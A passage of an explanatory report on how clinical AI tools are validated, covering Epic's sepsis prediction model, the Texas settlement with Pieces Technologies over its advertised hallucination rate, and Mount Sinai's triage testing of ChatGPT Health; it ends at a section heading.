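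## Epic's sepsis model and the test by an outside hospital

Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, also tested its own product. Its software includes a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 on Michigan's patients.

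Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. Michigan could run its test because it had both the scores and the records of what happened to the patients.

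### The count at Michigan

The team studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (6.6%). With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so the positive predictive value was 12% and the sensitivity was 33%.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Number |
|---|---|
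| Patients with sepsis | 66 |
| Patients the model flagged | 181 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 22 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 159 |
| Sepsis, but no flag | 44 |
| Flagged, with sepsis, and clinicians had not given antibiotics in time | 5 |

The last row best measures what the alert could add. Clinicians were already giving timely antibiotics to 17 of the 22 septic patients the alert flagged. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one it might have helped.

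Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, nevertheless said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

### Who counts as having sepsis

Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed as sepsis cases. Billing habits vary between hospitals and departments, so Michigan used clinical criteria. It counted patients who met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance definition, or who had a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours.

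An earlier test that used billing codes had given better results. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, studied 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals, with an Epic employee on the team. They found an area under the curve of 0.73. At an alert score of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66% and a positive predictive value of 44%. By their definition, 18% of the stays involved sepsis.

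The Colorado figures imply that the model flagged about 19% of patients without sepsis, close to Michigan's 17%. The Colorado alerts were right more often because a larger share of patients counted as septic and the model caught a larger share of those patients. If only 6.6% of the Colorado patients had counted as septic, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value would have been 20% instead of 44%.

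Those two studies also differ in other ways. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the sepsis definition by applying three definitions to the same scores, from a later version of the model, at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Depending on the definition, the number of septic patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals had the highest area under the curve, but its positive predictive value was 6.8%, against 11.4% for Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ failure.

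### An alert that follows the doctor

Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that a model trained this way learns to predict whether and when clinicians will recognise sepsis, although clinicians miss some cases.

Suppose a patient has a sepsis score of 3 at 9:45. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics and a blood culture. The model takes in these orders, and at 10:15 the patient's score jumps to 9 and triggers an alert. At 11:00 her test results show organ failure, and she meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who counts every alert before 11:00 will record a success with 45 minutes' warning, but the doctor received the alert 15 minutes after ordering treatment.

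Label leakage means that a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News that the model's 50 variables included medication orders (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). In Colorado, the score typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff first drew blood for lactate, a test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments there, which may explain some of the delay. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

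Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by changing only which scores they counted across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. Such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis in 85% of sepsis cases.

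| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the period when a warning would have been most useful, and the model's performance there is no better than chance. An outsider shown only the first row would think the model was good.

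Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the Epic model's drop might have occurred without leakage.

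### Counting patients or counting scores

A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day. Most studies use only the patient's highest score from the whole stay, or from before sepsis began if the patient developed it. A researcher can also check whether sepsis followed each score within a set time, such as eight hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted results both by patient and by score for 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts, again using the later version. Counting by patient gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one, while counting by score gave 0.62 and 24 false alerts. If the model wrongly flags a patient on Monday and Tuesday and then correctly on Wednesday, counting by patient records a single success.

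Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient makes a model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner and have less time to set off a false alarm. That fits Tufts, where those patients stayed a median of under five hours. In the Michigan data that Kamran and colleagues used, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five. Patients without sepsis therefore had far longer to reach a high score, so the same method could have made the model look worse at Michigan.

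### A different mix of patients

The model's performance also varied between hospitals when researchers used the same method at each. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common. Very sick patients can look septic when they are not, which may partly explain the difference.

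*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports areas under the curve from 0.54 to 0.72 at those nine hospitals. Pooling them with the two Michigan studies gave 0.65. The Michigan studies cover overlapping periods, so the pooled figure counts some patients twice, but leaving one out would hardly change it. All 11 results fell below Epic's range.

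Including emergency department patients can make a model look much better. At Mass General Brigham, the later version scored 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. Ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia raises a model's score, but doctors can make that distinction without help.

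### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich, the company said that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before deployment. Epic said an alert threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

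A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases that the model already missed. It could not have raised the area under the curve, which covers every threshold. The score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for real alerts, as Kamran and colleagues report. The model did identify the 183 patients, but clinicians would have had to assess nearly 7,000 patients to find them.

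In a statement that month, Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians said that Epic gave all customers a tool for checking the model on their own patients, and that details of the model's development were available to organisations that use Epic. Both are useful to a hospital that has already bought the software, but less useful to a reviewer who is not a customer or a hospital without analysts to run the check.

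Epic released a new version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that work began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper's publication cannot have prompted the work. The changes still addressed several of the criticisms. Epic adopted Sepsis-3 as its definition of sepsis and replaced a formula that used the same weights at every hospital with a model that a hospital can retrain on its own records.

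### Whether the gap closed

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new version, covering 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table also includes results from Mass General Brigham and Tufts. All six sets of results use the Sepsis-3 definition or a close variant and count by patient.

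| Site | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan (Wong and colleagues) | 0.82 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University (Wong and colleagues) | 0.85 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare (Wong and colleagues) | 0.90 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Wong and colleagues) | 0.92 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
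| Tufts Medicine, not retrained locally (Tuttle and colleagues) | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Epic told Wong and colleagues that its own tests gave 0.83 to 0.86, so the company's results and those of outside reviewers no longer differ on this measure. The new version also scored higher than the old one at all four of their sites when they ran both on the same patients. Currey and Tarabichi's 2025 study of emergency patients had also found the new version better, at 0.90 compared with 0.77 for the old. Some of the improvement since 2021 comes from how the model was tested, though. Even the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the four sites' patients and definition.

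Most of the new version's alerts are still false alarms. At Michigan, the old version flagged 18% of patients, and 12% of those flagged had sepsis. The new version, at 60% sensitivity, flags about 19% of patients, and 13% of those flagged have sepsis. It catches nearly twice the share of sepsis cases for much the same workload, but a nurse answering the alerts might not notice any difference.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of cases. Many of the excluded patients probably arrived obviously ill, but a hospital that expects the alert to cover everyone with sepsis should know they were left out.

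The newer results on timing are far better than the earlier area under the curve of 0.47. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, although their figure fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores up to the first lactate order.

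One weakness of the four-site study is that clinicians could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help qualify the patient as septic. Some of the model's apparent successes would then result from its own alerts. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not rise after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, nobody saw the model's scores, so the effect could not have occurred there.

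None of these studies tested whether the new version saves lives. For the old version, Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment is no better. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

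### What a reviewer now asks of a prediction tool

A reviewer now needs more from a developer than an area under the curve. She needs the exact rule used to decide which patients had the condition and when it began, and preferably results under a second rule. She also needs results that exclude every score recorded after the first sign that a clinician had acted, and a measure of how much warning the remaining alerts gave.

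A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If it gives 100 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 10 of them should develop it. The Michigan team found the old version poorly calibrated. At Mass General Brigham, the new version's scores, read as probabilities, were off by about five percentage points on average, in a population where only 2.9% had sepsis. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, so a doctor who read it that way might give antibiotics to someone who didn't need them.

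Alert burden has to be stated as the number of alerts that particular staff will answer. At Tufts there were 25 alerts for each correct one, so if a nurse spends five minutes on each, finding a correct alert takes about two hours of nursing time. A hospital may also have too few staff to answer them all. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which includes a case study of Epic's score at NewYork-Presbyterian, shows that a model with a higher area under the curve can do less good when staff time is limited. If a team can see only 20 patients a day, it matters little how well the model ranks the rest.

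Hospitals often reduce the burden of alerts by silencing further ones for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the area under the curve, counted by score, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. If the hospital plans to silence alerts, a reviewer should ask for results with the silencing switched on.

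All of this has to come from the hospital's own patients, because results from other hospitals don't show where to set the alert threshold. It had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch 60% of cases. The safest local validation is a silent trial, like the one at Mass General Brigham, but it needs enough sepsis cases. An emergency department with 60,000 patients a year, 3% of them septic, would see 450 cases in three months and could measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about five percentage points. A hospital with 5,000 patients a year would see about 38 cases in the same period, and its margin of error would be 16 percentage points. It would have to run the trial for about three years to match the larger hospital's precision, or pool its results with hospitals that treat similar patients.

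## Pieces Technologies and an advertised hallucination rate

University researchers challenged Epic's accuracy figure by testing the model on their own patients. A state attorney general challenged the figure advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software reads hospital records and writes running summaries of each patient's condition and treatment for doctors, nurses and case managers. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is false or unsupported material in a language model's output. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with the company over that figure.

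### What Texas alleged and what Pieces agreed to

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's section on *Voluntary Compliance*, this is a company's written promise to the state, and a district court must approve it. The company does not admit breaking the law by making it.

The state alleged that the advertised rate was "likely inaccurate" and that the company's claims "may have violated" the Texas law against deceptive trade practices, according to the law firm Kelley Drye in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. In his press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), Paxton stated more firmly that an investigation had found the company's claims deceptive. He also said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time.

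Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its figure was accurate. It told HIPAA Journal that the hallucination rate was the "sole focus" of the agreement. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces also said the press release misrepresented the agreement, which according to the company did not mention product safety.

Pieces must explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. It must also make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on the software. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says the state can rescind it after one. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement included no fine.

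Because Pieces can choose between disclosure and an audit, the settlement does not require anyone to test the figure. A hospital that reads a clear definition of "severe hallucination rate" will still not know whether the company counted correctly.

### The same digits, a hundred times apart

A year earlier, in August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) had announced its first million summaries and a much higher severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", or 1 in 1,000. The announcement's headline gave the rate as "<.001", the same number written as a proportion. Adding a percent sign to .001 makes it 1 in 100,000, the rate that Texas later questioned.

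The software may have improved a hundredfold in between. Pieces said in 2023 that its error rate was falling rapidly and that it was on course for less than one error in a million summaries. It also said it guaranteed the rate in its contracts. But the announcement did not define "severe" or explain how anyone found and counted the errors. A contractual guarantee is also poor evidence, because a hospital can only claim on it for errors that somebody notices.

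The difference matters because hospitals used the product at large scale. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 5,400 of those summaries would contain a severe hallucination, and at 1 in 100,000, about 54 would.

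### One in 100,000 of what?

An auditor would first have to decide which unit to use for the hallucination rate. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that the language model GPT-4 had written from 25 mock consultations. The team came from TORTUS, the scribe company in the MHRA's Airlock. The same errors give very different rates depending on the unit.

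| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Note sentences with a hallucination | 191 of 12,999 | 1.5% |
| Note sentences with a major hallucination | 84 of 12,999 | 0.65% |
| Major hallucinations per 100 notes | 84 in 450 notes | 19 |
| Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 1,712 of 49,590 | 3.5% |
| Omissions per note | 1,712 in 450 notes | 3.8 |

These notes averaged 29 sentences. If the Pieces rate of 1 in 100,000 had been per sentence, in summaries of that length, up to one summary in 3,500 would have contained a severe hallucination. Counting individual facts would make the rate look even lower. The whole summary is the most useful unit for a hospital, as the whole note was with TORTUS.

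The auditor also needs a written severity scale, because Pieces advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates and those words have no standard meaning. Asgari and colleagues use "major" in two senses. A major hallucination could change a patient's diagnosis or management, but "major" on their scale of harm includes the death of one patient. Abridge, another company that makes AI notes, calls an unsupported claim major if most clinicians would agree that it would probably worsen care or had a real chance of causing substantial harm. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) adapts a more systematic method from engineering, in which reviewers list the ways a summary can fail and rank them by criticality.

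Even when errors are graded on a scale, the cut-off for "severe" can affect the result. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Davis asked physicians to grade errors from 0 to 5. A false statement that a patient had diabetes got a 4, and a false statement that a patient was taking methadone got a 3. If "severe" starts at 4, the methadone error doesn't count as severe, although a doctor who believed it might prescribe differently.

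Finally, the definition has to specify whether errors are counted before or after people correct the text. Pieces said that its process included human supervision. If its staff removed errors before hospitals saw the summaries, the company could truthfully report a much lower rate than an unsupervised model would have. Hospitals would then be relying on those staff as well as the software, and would need to know if the company reduced their number.

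### Three hundred thousand summaries

If the rate is measured per summary and everyone accepts the severity scale, then by the rule of three an auditor needs to review 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to put the upper limit on the rate at 1 in 100,000.

If she finds one, she needs about 474,000 summaries for the same limit, and if she finds two, about 630,000. The product's true rate also has to be well below the advertised maximum for the company to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the advertised maximum, the probability of finding none in 300,000 summaries is e^−1.5, or 22%. If it is 1 in a million, the probability is still only 74%.

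The summaries must be a random sample from ordinary use, covering all the hospitals and the version now on sale. They should also come from different patients. The company's first million summaries described about 72,000 patients, or 14 summaries each. If the software wrongly records a patient as diabetic and repeats the error every day until she goes home, her summaries amount to one test. In the extreme case, where every error recurs throughout a patient's stay, a review that found no errors in all million summaries would only establish a limit of 3/72,000, or 1 in 24,000.

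A company can more easily get a very low error rate by dividing the number of errors users report by the number of summaries it has produced. With 50 reports of severe errors from 5.4 million summaries, the rate is below 1 in 100,000. But if users report only one in 20 severe errors, there were 1,000 of them and the true rate is about 1 in 5,400.

A study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel found that a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-written summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that speed, properly reviewing 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 250 clinicians. Taylor and colleagues report a median of 38 seconds for each assessment, which would reduce the total to about 3,200 hours. But that was the time physicians took to enter their ratings in a form, and they were rating notes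 of their own visits with patients. An auditor would have to read the patient's record first.

### Missed errors and disputed ones

As in the triage trial, the upper limit rises if reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only a share *s* of the severe errors, finding none in *n* summaries gives a limit of 3/(*ns*).

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far reviewers differ. It describes a program that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the program's suggestions from 25 summaries. At least one clinician judged 141 of them to be meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71. When one clinician confirmed an omission, the other agreed about 67% of the time on average.

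If an auditor's reviewers recognised 67% of severe hallucinations, 300,000 clean summaries would support a limit of only 1 in 67,000. She would need about 450,000 to support the advertised figure. Her reviewers might recognise a smaller share, because they would have to find the errors themselves. The clinicians in this study were shown each suspected omission with a short explanation of its context, and only had to decide whether it mattered.

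Disagreement about severity can also change the result. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians rated one AI-written summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it didn't mention that a course of antibiotics was already complete. Independent reviewers then decided that the summary posed no risk. They may have been right, but in an audit of 300,000 summaries, a similar ruling on a single severe error would decide whether the advertised rate stood. The company therefore shouldn't choose the person who makes that ruling.

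Software could do much of the searching. The program in *OmitEHR* costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, so screening 300,000 summaries would cost $9,000 to $39,000. However, Lin and colleagues measured how many of its suggestions were right, but not how many omissions it missed. The auditor could check a sample of the summaries in which a screening program found nothing, but she would again need to check 300,000 to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of them contained a severe error. Planting known errors and counting how many the program finds would take far less work, but this works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

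### What other products score

The following published studies did not test Pieces, but they give an idea of error rates in comparable AI-written text. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected doctors' comments on summaries from a tool built into the hospital record. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares newer models with physicians in writing ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning.

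| Study | Sample and reviewers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes from 25 mock consultations; two doctors per note, with a senior doctor settling disputes | 1.5% of note sentences | 3.5% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 draft visit notes; the physician who saw the patient | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Stanford University | 100 discharge summaries; physicians on the ward | 2% of summaries | 25% of summaries |
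| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries; free-text comments from 10 physicians | 5 in total | 46 in total |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits; reviewers compared summaries with the original notes | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital-stay summaries; two clinicians checked 10 suggested omissions for each | Not measured | 5.6 per summary (at least one clinician) or 2.8 (both) |
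| *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* | Records written by GPT-5.1 | 0.24 per record | 1.45 per record |

The way reviewers looked for errors probably explains much of the spread. Physicians in the Stanford pilot reported omissions in a quarter of the summaries. Lin and colleagues, also at Stanford, found that 24 of 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. The studies used different software and patients, but the pilot's physicians were reading summaries as part of their work, while the clinicians in the later study had a list of suspected errors to check. That list included no dummy suggestions, so the clinicians may also have agreed too readily.

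Some errors come from the test itself. In many of the hallucinations that Williams and colleagues counted, the model had filled in text redacted from the records, which would not happen in a hospital that used complete records. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, every scribe made errors, but the number per consultation varied considerably between scribes. The models in the table also differ in age, and models newer than GPT-5.1 may do better.

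The closest comparison with a "severe" rate comes from Taylor and colleagues, whose physicians gave a 4 or 5 to hallucinations in 9 of the 356 notes, or about 1 in 40. That is 2,500 times the rate Pieces advertised. A narrower definition of "severe", correction by staff before release and an easier task could each explain part of the gap, but it is large enough that a buyer should have asked how Pieces calculated its rate. The published studies were too small to confirm that rate for any product. Even if none of the 356 notes had contained a severe error, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 120.

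### What an advertising law can test

Consumer protection law can be useful when the buyer cannot check a claim. Texas applied it to a company that sells to health care organisations, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Texas AG uses consumer protection law*. Hospitals are more expert than ordinary consumers, but few could review 300,000 summaries. The state could investigate the company's advertised hallucination rate without showing that a summary had injured someone. The settlement gives other hospitals a reason to ask their own suppliers what an advertised rate means.

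The method depends on the company making a claim specific enough to test. Pieces advertised a hallucination rate, which the state could question. An attorney general would find it harder to challenge a competitor that calls its product "highly accurate" or publishes no error rate, so a cautious company may respond to the settlement by removing its numbers instead of measuring them better. States also usually enforce the law after the sale.

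A public buyer can get evidence earlier if it insists on it. Ontario approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, although 11 had not submitted the third-party reports or security certification it required, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the province's auditor general reviewed tests of all 20 suppliers' scribes on two simulated conversations, and every scribe had some problem with accuracy. Critics objected that the tests used older systems.

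The Texas settlement did not establish that the Pieces software was unsafe. If the true hallucination rate were 1 in 10,000, the advertised rate would be wrong by a factor of ten, but the software's summaries might still contain fewer dangerous errors than summaries written by doctors. In the poisoning study, physicians' own records contained 0.28 fabrications each, about as many as the models' records, but less than half as many omissions. To judge safety, a reviewer would have to compare the harm from errors that staff failed to correct with and without the software.

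An advertised hallucination rate could also be true for an unsafe product. Most of these studies count omissions separately from hallucinations. A company that counted the same way could truthfully advertise fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 summaries even if its software regularly left out penicillin allergies.

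## ChatGPT Health and testing without the developer's cooperation

Texas could question Pieces because the company had advertised a specific error rate. OpenAI gave no error rate when it launched ChatGPT Health, the part of its chatbot meant for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it through the ordinary web page. They reported that in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from two emergency scenarios, and other researchers have since disputed what it measures.

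### A product for consumers

ChatGPT Health let users connect their medical records and fitness apps, then ask about test results or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and first gave access to a small group of users. The often-quoted figure of 40 million daily users covers everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, not just ChatGPT Health users (Borgohain and Mariathas, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026).

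OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to consumers and doesn't sell it as a medical device, so no regulator reviewed the kind of file the FDA reviews for medical devices before launch. No hospital deploys it, so nobody has to write a local safety case. The Verge, quoted by Medical Economics (2026), reported that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, does not apply in this setting.

The remaining ways to demand evidence mostly work after launch. A device regulator could act if it decided the product's functions made it a device. A state attorney general could challenge a specific advertising claim, as Texas did. A court can order a company to hand over records in a lawsuit, and CBS News has covered a man who is suing OpenAI over alleged bad medical advice. Independent researchers have none of these powers and can only use the product as a patient would.

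There is good reason to test ChatGPT Health on emergencies despite OpenAI's disclaimer. The company also said that physicians had shaped how urgently the product encouraged people to see a clinician, which is a form of triage. In the study's published peer review file, one reviewer objected that people in a real emergency were more likely to call an ambulance. The Mount Sinai team replied that the product was available at all hours and did not turn emergencies away, and that OpenAI's own health test included them. If the reviewer is right, though, a failure would affect fewer people.

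### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's main public evidence was HealthBench, a test it had released in 2025. By January 2026, more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries had given the company feedback on model answers over 600,000 times. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Each criterion carries positive or negative points. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets.

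Suppose a conversation has three criteria: 10 points for sending the user to an emergency department, 5 for explaining why, and minus 8 for recommending a useless remedy. An answer that sends the user to an emergency department without explaining why, and also recommends the remedy, earns 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%. The overall score averages these percentages across all conversations, so a model can score well while handling one kind of emergency badly.

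OpenAI published the conversations, criteria, grading instructions and code, along with 60,896 judgements by physicians that outsiders can use to check the grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did this check before grading 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. It reported a score of 0.707 for GPT-4.1, where 1 is perfect agreement with physicians, close to the 0.709 that OpenAI had reported.

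This is much more than Pieces disclosed about its hallucination rate. But OpenAI's launch statement gave no HealthBench score for ChatGPT Health, and a score would have needed careful interpretation. When *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different model as the grader, one OpenAI model scored 6.9 points higher on the full test than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians also disagreed with each other in 22.5% of the cases that at least two of them had graded, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may still be wrong about many borderline emergencies.

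A more serious problem is that an answer can contain a dangerous error that no criterion covers. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single errors into otherwise unchanged answers, then graded both versions against the same criteria. The errors included wrong doses, missed contraindications and bad triage advice. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The scores often stayed the same, including in one example where the altered answer gave a dose a hundred times too high.

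Criteria that checked specific facts worked best, but whoever wrote them had to anticipate the error. A high HealthBench score is therefore good evidence that an answer contains what physicians expected to see, and weaker evidence that it contains nothing dangerous. Developers can also use such scores as a reward in training, which then does not penalise errors that the criteria miss.

### Sixty written patients

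*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* was published in *Nature Medicine* on February 23, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in 21 clinical areas, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and vital signs. Three physicians independently used published guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each of the 60 vignettes, and they agreed closely.

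The team then varied four details of each vignette: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as cost or transport made it hard to get care. This gave 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes. The researchers ran each version in a new conversation between January 9 and 11, collecting 960 responses.

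For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted only one level of urgency. The table shows the results for those.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

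ChatGPT Health did worst on the mildest cases and on emergencies. Most of its errors on the mildest cases were cautious, and it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. Its 33 errors on emergencies matter more, because each time it told a patient who needed emergency care to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

### Two emergencies

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The team later added four classic emergencies. The study's supplementary tables give the number of under-triaged responses for each.

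| Emergency | With test results or examination findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

ChatGPT Health's explanations give some idea of what went wrong. In the asthma case, it noted a raised carbon dioxide level, an early sign of respiratory failure, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In some of the ketoacidosis cases, it named the condition correctly, called it early or mild, and still advised a visit within two days. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will progress. The results fit that explanation, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

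The 52% under-triage rate also depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. It falls to 17% (33 of 192 responses) when the four classic emergencies are included. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health would under-triage the emergencies that real users describe, because the scenarios were not a random sample of real conversations.

### Why 960 responses are not 960 tests

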